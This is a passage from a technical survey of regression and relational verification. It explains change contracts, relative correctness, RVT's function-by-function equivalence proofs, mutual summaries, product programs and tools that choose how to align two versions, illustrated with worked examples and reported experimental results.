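Suppose the old version gets a number y from another function and, on some runs but not all, asserts that y > 0. The condition y > 0 is sufficient for the old version not to fail, but it isn't necessary, because a run with a negative y may never reach the assertion. Now suppose an edit subtracts 2 from y before the assertion. The edit introduces a regression, because the new version can fail even if the other function returns a positive number, such as 1.

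Suppose the old version asserts y > 0 on some runs and fails on the others regardless of y. Then y > 0 is a necessary but not sufficient condition for the old version to succeed. The new version asserts y > 0 if y is odd and y > 1 if y is even. If y is a positive whole number, whichever assertion applies will hold, so the new version is relatively correct and has also repaired a fault.

| Condition carried over | Useful result | What it establishes |
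|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | The new version can still fail | The edit introduced a regression |
| Necessary | The new version cannot fail | The new version is relatively correct |

A tool can only approximate these conditions in practice. A sufficient condition is still sufficient if the tool makes it stronger than necessary, but in the extreme case it becomes "false", which no input satisfies, and assuming it hides every warning. A necessary condition is still necessary if the tool makes it weaker, and in the extreme case it becomes "true", which hides nothing. Logozzo and colleagues therefore used necessary conditions in their implementation, which extends cccheck, a verifier for C# code. If it infers too weak a condition, programmers get extra warnings but don't miss a regression because of it.

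They tested it on the three largest projects in ActorFx, an open-source framework, using versions about three months apart:

| Project | Warnings for the new version alone | Warnings with conditions from the old version |
|---|---|---|
| ActorLib | 453 | 137 |
| ActorCore | 107 | 37 |
| System.Cloud | 266 | 52 |

The total number of warnings fell by 72.6 percent. The researchers then removed the remaining 226 by adding 153 ordinary contracts, which took a couple of hours and uncovered some bugs. They also tried the tool on a much larger production code base at Microsoft, comparing versions three weeks apart. In the functions that had changed, it proved another 568 assertions relatively correct and cut warnings by more than half.

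The researchers found that some of the assertions had counted as relatively correct because the new version had deleted them. An edit can therefore pass by removing the check it would have failed. One way to prevent this is to settle the list of checks before the edit and apply it to both versions.

### Who writes the contract, and how weak it can be

Yi and colleagues want the programmer to write the change contract and store it with the edit, next to the usual message describing the change. The programmer knows what the edit is for, but may make the same mistake in the code and the contract. If the bank wanted a limit of 1,000 and the programmer understood 100, the code will match the contract and the proof will succeed.

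A tool or a language model can also draft the contract. In *Formalizing Lightweight Verification of Software Component Composition*, McCamant and Ernst (2004) check a new component before installation, using descriptions that a tool generates from the code. *Invariant Diffs* (2019) describes a tool that lists which conditions two versions share and which have changed. Generating descriptions automatically saves effort, but a description generated from the new code includes its bugs. If a tool derived the payment contract from the version with the wrong limit, the contract would give the limit as 1,000. A person still has to decide whether each difference is intended.

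A contract can also be so weak that every edit satisfies it. The rule that outputs must be equal wherever the contract declares no change offers some protection, since a programmer who forgets to mention a case gets a stricter contract. It doesn't help if the contract declares a change everywhere and then requires nothing in particular:

```
changed behavior
  ensures true;
```

A quick way to test a contract is to check it with the old program as both the old and the new version. If the edit is supposed to change something, the old program should violate the contract. Clauses A and B of the payment contract don't pass this test, because the old program satisfies them when compared with itself. The version that requires a result of 0 above 100 passes, since the old program pays 150 from a balance of 200. The test is no use for refactoring, where the old program should satisfy the contract.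 A programmer can also introduce faults on purpose, like the three in the table, and see how many the contract catches.

Neither test can show that the contract describes what the users want, so someone other than its author should read it. Change contracts are usually short enough to make this practical. In one of the Joda-Time examples, the edit deleted 1,417 lines and inserted 3,524, while the change contract had two lines and the ordinary contracts another ten. But that change contract covered only one function, so a reviewer would still need other assurance about the rest of the edit.

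## Proving equivalence one function at a time

A relational contract states how two versions should relate, but a tool still has to prove that they do. A single formula describing two versions of a large program would be enormous, and it couldn't include every iteration of a loop when the number of iterations depends on the input. Godlin and Strichman avoid both problems by comparing one pair of functions at a time. Each formula is about as large as two functions, however large the program is. Godlin built the method into a tool for C programs, RVT (Regression Verification Tool). Its main use is to prove partial equivalence in the 2008 sense, which ignores runs that hang.

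### Starting with the functions that call no others

RVT begins by turning every loop into a function that calls itself. For example, the old loop that computes s becomes:

```
add_from(i, s, n, c):
    if i < n:  return add_from(i+1, s + i*c, n, c)
    return s
```

Calling add_from(0, 0, n, c) gives the same result as the loop. After this step, a program can repeat code only by recursion, so one rule for recursion also covers loops.

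RVT then matches each function in the old version, including those it made from loops, with its counterpart in the new one. Its rule requires both to take the same number of arguments and return the same number of results. If a function exists in only one version, RVT can inline it by copying its code into the functions that call it.

Next, RVT works through the call graph, a diagram with an arrow from each function to every function it calls, starting with the functions that call no others. Once it has proved a pair equivalent, it replaces every call to either function with a call to the same uninterpreted function, a stand-in defined only by the rule that equal inputs give equal outputs. The stand-in's inputs include any global variables and memory that the function it replaces reads, and its outputs include any that the function changes.

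Veitsman illustrates the order with a program of six functions, to which the new version adds a seventh:

| Step | Pair | What RVT does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | f3 | Accepts the pair, because the code is identical |
| 2 | f4 | Accepts the pair for the same reason |
| 3 | f6 | Compares the two bodies |
| 4 | f2 | Replaces the calls to f3 and f4, inlines the new function f7, and compares |
| 5 | f5 | Replaces the calls to f6 and f5's calls to itself, and compares |
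| 6 | f1 | Replaces all remaining calls and compares |

Two versions of a function with identical code are equivalent as long as every function they call is also equivalent to its counterpart. Otherwise, a function that nobody has edited can still behave differently.

### Assume that the calls agree, then compare the bodies

Step 5 needs a special rule. Because f5 calls itself, RVT can't finish with everything f5 calls before it starts on f5. The rule for such a pair is:

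```
assume:    given equal arguments, the recursive calls return equal results
prove:     given equal arguments, the two bodies return equal results
conclude:  the two functions are partially equivalent
```

Godlin and Strichman took the idea from Hoare's rule for a single recursive procedure, which Sayedoff and Strichman date to 1971. To use the rule, one assumes that the recursive calls satisfy the postcondition, then proves that the body does too.

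Their example is a pair of functions that compute the greatest common divisor of two non-negative whole numbers:

```
gcd1(a, b):                  gcd2(x, y):

if b = 0:  g = a             z = x
else:                        if y > 0:
    a = a mod b                  z = gcd2(y, z mod y)
    g = gcd1(b, a)           return z
return g
```

Here "a mod b" is the remainder of a divided by b. Given 48 and 18, both functions call themselves with (18, 12), then (12, 6), then (6, 0), and return 6.

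To compare the bodies, RVT replaces both recursive calls with the same uninterpreted function U. The functions, now "isolated", contain no loops or recursion, and on equal inputs they return:

| Input | gcd1 returns | gcd2 returns |
|---|---|---|
| b = 0 | a | a |
| b > 0 | U(b, a mod b) | U(b, a mod b) |

The solver searches for values of a and b that make the results differ, and finds none. It only has to establish that U receives the same arguments on both sides, so the proof doesn't depend on what U returns or on the definition of a common divisor.

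RVT writes a small C program that runs both isolated functions on the same arbitrary input and asserts that their results are equal. It passes this program to CBMC, a model checker that normally explores only a limited number of loop passes and nested calls. The isolated functions contain no loops or nested calls, so this limit leaves no executions unchecked.

The restriction to non-negative numbers is necessary because the two functions can differ on negative inputs. In C, gcd1(7, −3) returns 1, while gcd2(7, −3) immediately returns 7 because −3 is not greater than 0. The arguments of the recursive calls must also be non-negative, or the assumption about those calls would not apply. They are, because a mod b is non-negative when a is non-negative and b is positive.

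### Why the argument isn't circular

Godlin and Strichman prove the rule sound by induction on call depth, comparing one finished run of each version on the same input. The induction works because the rule assumes equivalence only for calls made inside the current one, and in a run that finishes, those calls have fewer levels of calls below them. The rule is therefore not circular, although it appears to assume what it sets out to prove.

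If neither run makes any calls, U has no effect. The solver's proof about the isolated bodies applies directly to the real ones, so the results are equal.

Suppose the claim holds for all pairs of runs with at most k levels of calls, and consider a pair in which the deeper run has k + 1. Each call that either body makes starts a run with at most k levels, so an old call and a new call with the same arguments return the same result. A single function U could therefore have returned all of these results. Both runs are then possible runs of the isolated bodies, which the solver has already shown to agree.

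For 48 and 18, the reasoning starts with the calls on (6, 0), where both versions return 6 without calling anything. It then moves to the calls on (12, 6), then (18, 12), and finally the original call.

A run that never ends has no depth, so the induction doesn't cover it, and the rule proves only partial equivalence. Suppose an edit adds a line at the start of gcd2 that calls gcd2(x, y) and discards the result. The isolated bodies still return equal values, so the proof succeeds, but the new gcd2 never returns.

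Sometimes several functions call one another in a circle, so none of them can be proved first. RVT treats them as a group. It assumes that calls within the group agree across the two versions, and must prove that each function's old and new bodies agree. If one of these proofs fails, the rule doesn't establish equivalence for the other functions either, because their proofs relied on the assumption that the whole group agreed.

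### A rule for mutual termination

Godlin and Strichman's second rule catches the careless edit. It requires paired functions to be partially equivalent and to make matching calls. On equal inputs, whenever one isolated body calls a function, the other must call its counterpart with the same arguments. If both conditions hold for every pair, either both versions stop on a given input or neither does.

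The original gcd functions meet the conditions. One calls itself when b ≠ 0 and the other when y > 0, which are equivalent tests for non-negative numbers, and both pass the same arguments. With the extra line, gcd2 also makes a call with its original arguments, and gcd1 has no matching call.

To see why the rule works, suppose the old version stops on some input and the new one doesn't. Since there are no loops left, the new version must be stuck in a call that never returns. Its earlier calls returned the same results as the old version's, so the old version makes this call too, and in the old version the call returns. The same reasoning applies inside that call, and inside the next one down. But the old version's run has finitely many levels of calls, and at the deepest level it makes none, so the new version can't be stuck in a call there, which contradicts the assumption that it never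 stops.

Ordinary termination proofs usually require someone to find a quantity that shrinks with every call and can't shrink forever, but this rule doesn't. A third rule extends the approach to programs that run indefinitely by also requiring paired functions to read the same number of inputs, and to make their calls and produce their outputs in the same order.

### Equivalent programs that the method rejects

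Replacing a function with U discards almost everything about it, and sometimes the proof needs what was lost. Backes, Person and colleagues (2013), in *Regression Verification using Impact Summaries*, give this example:

```
old:  if v is divisible by 4:  return is_even(v + 4)
      otherwise:               return 0

new:  if v is divisible by 4:  return is_even(v + 2)
      otherwise:               return 0
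```

Both versions return 1 when v is divisible by 4, because v + 4 and v + 2 are then both even. After isolation, one returns U(v + 4) and the other U(v + 2). Isolation removes the information that U tests for even numbers, so the solver reports a difference that can't occur.

Veitsman restores some of the lost information by working out which values a function can return. In one of his examples, two recursive functions would return different numbers if their recursive call returned a negative number. The real functions never return a negative number, but U might. His method starts by allowing the recursive call to return anything, and calculates which values the function could then return. It then limits the call to those values and recalculates, repeating this until the set stops changing. RVT then restricts U to that set. If RVT has already proved a pair equivalent, it can restrict U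 further, to the values the analysis allows for both functions.

The method can also fail when a called function has changed but its caller still behaves the same. Suppose a subscription function uses the payment program to collect a fixed fee of 40. The new limit of 100 never affects this fee, so the old and new subscription functions are equivalent. But the old and new payment functions are not equivalent, so RVT can't replace them with a single U.

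Inlining can solve both problems when the called function isn't recursive. In the first example, it would add the test for even numbers to the formula, and the solver could then prove that the versions agree. However, inlining makes the formula larger, and doing it everywhere would lose the advantage of comparing functions separately.

### Functions that recurse at different rates

The recursion rule works best when both versions call themselves with the same arguments. Here are two functions from Veitsman's thesis that add the numbers from 1 to n:

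```
sum1(n):  if n <= 1:  return n
          return n + (n-1) + sum1(n-2)

sum2(n):  if n <= 1:  return n
          return n + sum2(n-1)
```

For n = 3, the isolated versions return 3 + 2 + U(1) and 3 + U(2). The solver cannot prove that these are equal.

Unrolling sum2 once, by replacing its recursive call with a copy of its body, helps because sum2 then handles two numbers at a time, as sum1 does. For n = 3, both versions give 3 + 2 + U(1). But for n = 2, sum1 gives 2 + 1 + U(0), while the unrolled sum2 reaches its base case and gives 2 + 1 without another recursive call. The solver can't prove these results equal because it isn't given that U(0) is 0.

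Veitsman therefore divides the inputs into two groups. For inputs on which either unrolled function reaches a base case, RVT keeps the real recursive calls and follows them until they end, which often takes only a few steps. For all other inputs, it uses U as before. In his version, the user had to choose how many times to unroll each function, and RVT handled only functions with a single recursive call.

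In 2022, Sayedoff and Strichman removed both restrictions. Their main example is a pair of functions for the Fibonacci numbers, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. Here are the recursive calls for n > 3:

| Function | Recursive calls |
|---|---|
| fib1 | fib1(n−1) + fib1(n−2) |
| fib2 | fib2(n−2) + fib2(n−2) + fib2(n−3) |
| fib1 after unrolling the call on n−1 | fib1(n−2) + fib1(n−3) + fib1(n−2) |

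After the unrolling, both functions call themselves with n−2 and n−3, and the ordinary rule succeeds.

RVT uses CBMC to find this unrolling. RVT generates a program in which each recursive call can either go one level deeper or stop and record its argument. The program asserts that the two functions always record different sets of arguments. If CBMC finds a counterexample, the choices that made the sets equal are the unrolling.

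For the remaining inputs, n ≤ 3, RVT uses symbolic execution, which runs a program on symbols instead of numbers and works out the conditions for following each path. Sayedoff and Strichman prefer it to CBMC here because CBMC would put the whole tree of calls into one formula, and that tree grows exponentially with depth when functions make several calls each. If a function makes different recursive calls on different paths, for example for odd and even n, RVT looks for a separate unrolling for each pair of paths.

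None of the other tools they tried could prove these Fibonacci functions equivalent, including the one that Felsing and colleagues built. Their own method still has clear limits:

- No unrolling can match a function that adds up an array from the front with one that adds it up from the back.
- A redundant call can prevent a match. One version of the Fibonacci function always computes the results for n−1, n−2 and n−3 but uses only two of them, and RVT finds no unrolling that gives the unused call a partner.
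- Following the real calls can take too long. This happened with two functions for Pascal's triangle, in which one chain of calls could become very long even though another had reached its base case.

### Mutual summaries

The loop pair causes a different problem. As a recursive function, the new loop has an extra argument, t:

```
add_from_new(i, s, t, n, c):
    if i < n:  return add_from_new(i+1, s + t, t + c, n, c)
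    return s
```

The old function takes four arguments and the new one takes five, so the same U can't replace both. Hawblitzel, Kawaguchi and colleagues, in *Towards Modularly Comparing Programs using Automated Theorem Provers*, replace the fixed requirement of "equal inputs, equal outputs" with a mutual summary. This is a formula relating the inputs and outputs of two functions, and it must hold for every pair of finished runs. For the loop pair, it could be:

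```
if i, s, n and c are equal in both versions, and t = i*c,
then the results are equal
```

As before, we assume the summary for the recursive calls and prove it for the bodies. If i has reached n, both functions return s. Otherwise, both make a recursive call with i + 1. The old version passes on s + i·c and the new one s + t, which are equal because t = i·c. The new version also passes on t + c, which equals (i + 1)·c, so the calls meet the summary's conditions and return equal results. The conditions also hold at the start, when i and t are both 0. In a proof about the loops themselves, these conditions would be the coupling invariant, which links the variables of both versions at every paired step.

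Mutual summaries can also express relations other than equality. Hawblitzel and colleagues compare an ordinary factorial function with one that carries the running product as an extra argument a. Their summary is that, for equal n, the second result is a times the first. For the payment functions, a summary could specify that the results are equal if the balances are equal and the request is at most 100. This condition is enough to prove the subscription function equivalent.

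A second kind of contract, relative termination, gives conditions under which one function stops whenever the other does. Partial equivalence doesn't carry over through a series of updates on its own, but it does if each new version is also guaranteed to stop on every input where its predecessor did.

The drawback is that someone has to find the summaries. One line is enough for the loop pair. A harder example has two functions that update every item in a list, one from the front and the other from the back. Proving them equivalent took six mutual summaries, three termination conditions and three auxiliary procedures, mainly to show that the order of the updates doesn't matter.

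Hawblitzel and colleagues were adding these ideas to SymDiff, a Microsoft tool that compares programs after translating them into an intermediate language called Boogie. By default, SymDiff can summarise called functions with uninterpreted functions, much as RVT does, but users can specify a different relation between the two versions. Lahiri and colleagues also used SymDiff to explore relative correctness.

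### Threads

An uninterpreted function always returns the same output for the same input, so it can't represent a function whose result depends on how threads are scheduled. Chaki and colleagues extended function-by-function comparison to multithreaded programs by adding two proof rules. These rules reduce the comparison to one between sequential functions, so the prover doesn't have to check every order in which the threads could run.

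For this to be sound, the comparison has to cover more than the final result. In the earlier example, swapping "a = y" and "x = 1" doesn't change the result if thread 1 runs alone. A check that compares the order of reads and writes to shared variables would still detect the edit, because the new version writes x before reading y.

### Comparing only what the edit can affect

Backes and colleagues reduce the work without replacing functions. Proteus, a tool they developed at NASA, first finds the statements that differ between the versions. It then marks every statement the edit might affect, either because the statement uses a changed value or because a changed condition determines whether it runs. It also marks the statements that supply values to those already marked.

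Here is one of their examples, in which the edit changes only the first condition:

```
if x > 0:  a = a + 1,  otherwise  a = a + 2      (x > 0 becomes x <= 0)
if y > 0:  b = b + 1,  otherwise  b = b + 2
```

This code has four paths, since each of its two conditions can be true or false. But the second line neither affects the first nor depends on it, so the tool can drop everything about y and b and compare only what happens to a, which is called an impact summary. The researchers prove that two versions have equivalent impact summaries if and only if their full behaviour is equivalent, up to a fixed limit on loop passes and recursive calls. Within that limit, the tool doesn't raise the false alarms that uninterpreted functions cause, but it gives an inconclusive result if the program has runtime errors or calls unsupported libraries.

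### Results and running times

According to a 2009 talk on Strichman and Godlin's work, RVT had automatically proved the equivalence of "some nontrivial programs". That description doesn't include the programs' size or how long the proofs took. Veitsman, and Sayedoff and Strichman, describe pairs of short functions, each under about 20 lines. These examples show which kinds of edit RVT can handle, but not how well it would work on a large program.

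Backes and colleagues measured how much time SymDiff saves by summarising functions instead of inlining them. They used different versions of three C programs:

| Program | Comparisons | Functions summarised | Functions inlined |
|---|---|---|---|
| tcas | 4 | 12.9 to 14.3 seconds | 15.0 to 18.2 seconds |
| wbs | 4 | 13.7 to 14.6 seconds | 13.8 to 14.4 seconds |
| replace | 1 | 31.9 seconds | Almost 30 minutes |

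Summarising the functions made little difference for the first two programs but made SymDiff more than 50 times faster on the third. It caused no false alarms in the nine comparisons, although the is_even example shows that it can.

They also ran Proteus on 19 pairs of versions and found 15 equivalent. For two of the 19 pairs, both from a program called kernel, symbolic execution of all paths didn't finish within an hour. Proteus completed each of those comparisons in under four minutes by skipping a loop that the edit couldn't affect. On the other 17 pairs, it saved at most two or three seconds and was sometimes slightly slower. The researchers acknowledge that the programs were relatively small and expect larger savings on larger ones, but they didn't test this. For the program replace, both tools followed loops for only four passes, so neither would have detected an edit that first made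 a difference on the fifth pass.

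## Joining two programs into one and proving the relation

The mutual summary for the loop pair relates two complete function calls. Relational Hoare logic also relates smaller pieces of code, down to single statements, so a prover can connect the two versions at any point in their runs. Benton's 2004 paper made the idea well known, but Nissim Francez had introduced a logic of this kind in 1983, as Dickerson, Mukherjee and Delaware note in their 2024 paper on the verification tool KestRel.

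### A Hoare triple for two programs

A relational triple has the form {P} Old ~ New {Q}. The relational precondition P and the relational postcondition Q are statements about the variables of both versions. To keep the variables apart, s1 stands for the old version's s and s2 for the new version's. For the loop pair, the triple is:

```
{n1 = n2 and c1 = c2}   Old ~ New   {s1 = s2}
```

It means if the versions start in states that satisfy P and both finish, their final states satisfy Q. This particular triple expresses partial equivalence in the 2008 sense. Adding to P a condition on the inputs turns it into conditional equivalence. Relative correctness needs a different Q, the condition that if the old version passed its checks, so did the new one.

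Barthe (2019), in *Introduction to relational verification*, a set of lecture slides, gives these rules for matching statements:

| Statements | Conclusion | What the prover has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Assignments | {P} x1 := e1 ~ x2 := e2 {Q} | P implies Q with e1 in place of x1 and e2 in place of x2 |
| Conditionals | {P} if b1 then A1 else B1 ~ if b2 then A2 else B2 {Q} | P implies b1 = b2; {P and b1} A1 ~ A2 {Q}; {P and not b1} B1 ~ B2 {Q} |
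| Loops | {J} while b1 do A1 ~ while b2 do A2 {J and not b1} | J implies b1 = b2; {J and b1} A1 ~ A2 {J} |

For example, suppose the old version runs s1 := s1 + i1·c1, the new one runs s2 := s2 + t2, and we want s1 = s2 afterwards. The assignment rule replaces s1 and s2 in that equation with the expressions assigned to them, so the prover has to show that s1 + i1·c1 = s2 + t2 before the assignments run.

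The conditional rule works only if both versions take the same branch. The payment programs do so when their balances and requests are equal and the request is at most 100, because both then pay exactly when the balance covers the request. With a balance of 200 and a request for 150, they take different branches. A one-sided rule deals with this by splitting on one version's condition while the other version stands still. Using it once for each version gives four cases. Here they are for clause B of the payment contract, New ≤ Old, with equal balances and equal non-negative requests:

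| Old version | New version | Why New ≤ Old |
|---|---|---|
| Pays | Pays | Both pay the full request |
| Pays | Refuses | 0 is at most the request |
| Refuses | Refuses | Both pay 0 |
| Refuses | Pays | Impossible, since the new version also checks the balance |

One-sided rules let the logic handle versions that follow different paths. But with these rules, the code no longer determines which rule comes next, so the prover has to choose, a drawback Barthe also lists.

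### Running one program after the other

An ordinary verifier can also prove a relational triple, without any special logic. We rename the variables so that the two versions share none, put the new program after the old one, and prove the ordinary triple {P} Old; New {Q}. Neither program can affect the other, so the combined program ends in the same two states as separate runs would. This method is called self-composition, a name that fits best when both programs are copies of the same one, as in a check for leaks of private information.

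Self-composition is relatively complete, meaning that if the relation holds, a proof about the combined program exists, provided that the invariants can be written in the chosen logic and that the prover can use any true fact of arithmetic. The second condition is needed because no proof system can prove every true statement of arithmetic.

The loop pair shows why such proofs are hard to find. By the time the new loop starts, the old one has finished, and the prover knows only what the assertion between them says about s1. That assertion has to determine s1 exactly, so each loop needs the closed form. With c and n for the shared inputs, the invariants are:

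```
old loop:   s1 = c*i1*(i1-1)/2  and  i1 <= n
new loop:   s2 = c*i2*(i2-1)/2  and  t2 = i2*c  and  i2 <= n
```

For n ≥ 0, i1 and i2 both equal n when the loops stop, so s1 and s2 both equal c·n(n−1)/2. A negative n needs a separate argument, because neither loop runs and both programs return 0, while the formula generally gives another value. The prover has carried out full functional verification of both programs, which the comparison was meant to avoid. Francez observed in 1983 that proofs about this kind of composition often end up doing this work.

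Calls to other code make the problem worse. Dickerson and colleagues describe a payroll program that schedules a bonus for each employee in a list. The new version calculates part of the bonus once, before the loop, instead of on every pass.

If the programs run one after the other, the proof needs a full specification of the scheduling function and an exact description of the list of payments. Running them side by side removes both requirements, because the proof can treat the scheduler as an uninterpreted function and assume only that the same call on the same list has the same effect.

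Experiments confirm the difficulty, though not for every verifier. Dickerson and colleagues ran the programs in sequence on 26 benchmarks with loops, and the verifier Dafny proved none of them. A second verifier, SeaHorn, proved seven benchmarks with loops this way. The researchers suspect it succeeded because it requires fixed-size arrays.

### Building a product program

In 2011, Barthe, Crespo and Kunz proposed merging the two programs more closely, so that related steps sit next to each other. The simplest such product runs both versions in step. It pairs their statements in order, and replaces two loops with a single loop whose body contains both bodies. For the loop pair, this gives:

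```
s1 = 0;  i1 = 0
s2 = 0;  t2 = 0;  i2 = 0
assert (i1 < n1) = (i2 < n2)
while i1 < n1:
    s1 = s1 + i1*c1
    s2 = s2 + t2
    t2 = t2 + c2
    i1 = i1 + 1;  i2 = i2 + 1
    assert (i1 < n1) = (i2 < n2)
```

A proof about the product also applies to the original pair if, from any two starting states, the product either fails an assertion or ends in the same two states as running the programs separately. The verifier then has to show that if P holds at the start, no assertion can fail and Q holds at the end.

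Without the assertions, the verifier could prove equality for runs that the new version never makes. Suppose the new loop has the hidden cap of 1,000 iterations. The product would keep running the new loop's body after pass 1,000, and the verifier would prove the results equal. With the assertions, the product checks that i1 < n1 agrees with "i2 < n2 and i2 < 1000", and the assertion fails when i reaches 1,000 and n is larger.

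According to Barthe, products of this kind can prove exactly the same relations as the rules for matching statements. They are easy to use but incomplete, because equivalent programs may follow different paths. More general products also allow one version to branch or loop alone. These are relatively complete for deterministic programs, but a pair of programs then has many possible products, some much easier to verify than others.

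### The proof for the loop pair

The coupling invariant for the product above is:

```
i1 = i2,   s1 = s2,   t2 = i2*c
```

Here c is the shared value of c1 and c2, and n1 = n2 throughout because neither loop changes its inputs. The proof has three parts.

At the start, i and s are 0 in both versions and t is 0, which equals 0·c.

Now suppose the invariant holds before a pass. As in the proof with the mutual summary, both versions add i·c to s, and t becomes (i + 1)·c as i becomes i + 1. The invariant therefore holds after the pass.

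Since i and n are equal in both versions, the two loop conditions always agree. No assertion in the product can fail, and both loops stop together. At that point the invariant gives s1 = s2, which is the required result.

This proof doesn't specify what s is, and it covers negative n without a separate case. It also shows that the loops stop on the same inputs, which the relational triple alone doesn't require.

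A faulty edit makes one of the steps fail. If the programmer adds c to t before adding t to s, the new version adds (i + 1)·c where the old one adds i·c. For n = 1 and c = 1, the old version returns 0 and the new one returns 1. A step can also fail when the edit is correct. If we leave t2 = i2·c out of the invariant, a solver can choose i = 0 and t = 5, a state the real programs never reach, and report that the sums diverge.

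Compiler writers call edits like this, which replace multiplication with addition, strength reduction. Dickerson and colleagues tested a strength-reduction benchmark. Dafny failed when the programs ran in sequence but succeeded with the aligned product in 6.3 seconds, including the time to build it. SeaHorn failed even with the aligned product. The invariant is much simpler than the closed form, but a verifier still has to find it and reason about the multiplication in t = i·c.

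### When the passes don't match one to one

Alignment, the choice of which steps to pair, was easy for the loop pair because both versions do the same work on each pass. Suppose a programmer instead unrolls the old loop twice, so that each pass handles two values of i:

```
s = 0;  i = 0
while i + 1 < n:
    s = s + i*c + (i+1)*c
    i = i + 2
if i < n:  s = s + i*c
```

For n = 5, the old version makes five passes, while the new version makes two and then handles i = 4 separately. Pairing the passes one to one fails after the first pass, when i is 1 in the old version and 2 in the new one. If we pair each new pass with two old passes, i and s are equal at every paired step.

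Pairing the two programs' steps poorly can bring back the formulas that the product was supposed to avoid. In an example that Dickerson and colleagues take from earlier work, one program adds x to y on each of 2x passes through a loop. The other adds x to y on each of x passes and then doubles y. For x = 3, both return 18. If the product runs two passes of the first loop for each pass of the second, the invariant is simply that y1 = 2·y2 and that the first loop has twice as many passes left. If it runs one pass of each at a time, the second loop finishes while the first still has x passes to go. Both sums are then x², and the prover needs that fact to show that the remaining passes double y1.

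Reversing a loop causes a different problem. Let the new version add the same terms i·c, but start at i = n − 1 and count down to 0. For n = 4 and c = 3:

| Passes completed | s counting up | s counting down | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 3 | 15 | 12 |
| 3 | 9 | 18 | 9 |
| 4 | 18 | 18 | 0 |

The loops make the same number of passes, but their running sums differ partway through. They can still be run in step, with the invariant that the difference between the sums is c·k·(n − k) after k passes. Finding this invariant takes about as much insight as finding the closed form, and it exists only because the terms follow a regular pattern. If the loops added up an arbitrary array, the proof would have to describe sums over parts of the array and use the fact that the order of addition doesn't matter.

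### Letting a tool choose the alignment

Even if a tool considers at most k passes of each loop at a time, it can pair two loops in k·k ways, and a program may contain many loops. Researchers have tried several methods of searching these possibilities.

In *Automated Hypersafety Verification*, Farzan and Vandikas start with all the orders in which the programs' steps could interleave. Because the programs share no variables, the order doesn't affect the result, so a proof needs to cover only a representative set of interleavings, which they call a reduction. Examples include running one program after the other and running them in step.

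Their example is a program that multiplies by repeated addition. To prove that (a + b)·c = a·c + b·c, they compare three copies of it. If the copies run one after another, the proof has to use the fact that the first copy returns (a + b)·c, which involves multiplying variables. A better order pairs the first copy's first a passes with the second copy, and its remaining b passes with the third. After every paired pass, the first copy's result then equals the sum of the other two. Their tool, Weaver, searches for a proof and a reduction together. If a candidate proof doesn't cover any complete reduction, Weaver uses the runs the proof misses to improve it.

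*Relational Verification via Invariant-Guided Synchronization* (Zhou, Heath and Harris, 2019) presents a tool, Pequod, that starts with short runs by limiting the number of recursive calls. Pequod uses a solver to find invariants for every order of stepping through the two programs, then looks for an order in which the same pair of functions comes up again with the same invariants. If it finds one, it can then reuse the earlier claim as an assumption, as in the recursion rule, which extends the proof to runs of any length. Otherwise, it raises the limit and starts again.

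For example, Pequod compares a recursive function that adds the numbers from 1 to n with a version that carries a running total. It pairs the recursive function with the second version's helper function and finds that the recursive function's result plus the running total equals the helper's result.

Pequod proved 26 of the 30 benchmarks whose results the researchers list, while self-composition could solve only the simplest. Pequod timed out on the other four, one of which was to prove that multiplication gives the same result in either order. Two competing tools proved three of those four, although one tool needed a hint for one proof. The solver sometimes produced facts about short runs, such as "x is 1 and y is 1", when the general proof needed "x equals y".

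Sometimes the best alignment depends on the data. *Property Directed Self Composition* (Shemer, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a function that inserts a secret number into a sorted array. One loop searches for the right position. After the insertion, a second loop continues counting to the end of the array so that the final count doesn't reveal the position. Checking this means comparing two runs with different secrets.

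Suppose the array is 2, 5, 9 and the secrets are 3 and 7. The run with 3 finds its position first. If both runs continue in step, the run with 7 goes on counting while the other inserts its number, and the counts no longer match. The tool PDSC finds a schedule that makes one run wait while the other inserts. It can then pair the second loop of one run with the search loop of the other, since both add 1 to the count on each pass.

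PDSC starts by running the programs in step. When a model checker finds an apparent violation, PDSC rules out the scheduling choice that led to it and tries another. It builds both schedules and invariants from a given list of conditions, such as "the counts are equal". If it reports no solution, no combination of those conditions works, though a longer list might. The researchers chose five examples for which running in step isn't enough. PDSC proved all five, in 2.8 to 58.2 seconds, and the competing tool Synonym proved none. The two tools performed similarly on programs from earlier studies, most of which only needed to be run in step.

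KestRel, the tool by Dickerson and colleagues, separates the choice of alignment from the proof. It starts with the two programs in sequence and applies rewriting rules that preserve their behaviour, such as merging two loops or unrolling one. It stores the results in an e-graph, a data structure that represents many equivalent programs by sharing their common parts. Every product in the e-graph behaves the same as the original programs run in sequence, so a poor choice of alignment can make the proof fail but can't make it unsound.

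KestRel first picks a product with few separate loops and gives it to a verifier. If that fails, it runs candidate products on random inputs and scores them. It prefers products that merge more loops and leave fewer passes for one program to complete alone. These are the results for benchmarks with loops, using Dafny:

| Method | Proved, out of 26 |
|---|---|
| Programs in sequence | 0 |
| KestRel, choosing from the code alone | 18 |
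| KestRel, also using test runs | 23 |

Two of the three failures needed loop conditions that KestRel's rules can't create, and the third needed more complicated invariants. Some of the successful proofs relied on hints about invariants from the researchers, so the process wasn't fully automatic. The gain was smaller with SeaHorn, where the number of proofs rose from 12 to 16 out of 22 benchmarks, some of which had no loops.

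These experiments used short programs, mostly from earlier research papers, so they don't show how often a tool would find a good alignment for an ordinary edit to a large program.

### Asymmetric products

The products so far compare every run of one version with every run of the other. Refinement requires only that each run of the new version match some run of the old one. In 2013, Barthe, Crespo and Kunz introduced asymmetric products, which *Coupling proofs are probabilistic product programs* (2016) describes as a generalisation that covers refinement as well as relations between all pairs of runs.

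The difference lies in who makes the old version's choices. Take the old step "choose x such that x > 0" and its replacement, x := 5. An ordinary product fails on this pair as soon as the old version chooses 1. For refinement, the prover may choose the old value, provided that the old version permits it:

```
x2 = 5             the new version's step
x1 = x2            the prover's choice for the old version
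assert x1 > 0      the old version permits this choice
```

The assertion holds and the values match, so the step is a refinement. If the new version set x to −5, the assertion would fail.

The prover must also show that the chosen old run finishes. If the old version has a loop with no counterpart in the new one, the proof must show that this loop stops. Otherwise, an old run that never ends could count as a match for any new result.

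Alignment matters here too, because the prover can copy a value only after the new version has chosen it. If the old program chooses at the start and the new one makes the corresponding choice at the end, the product has to delay the old program's choice or let the prover predict the new program's choice.

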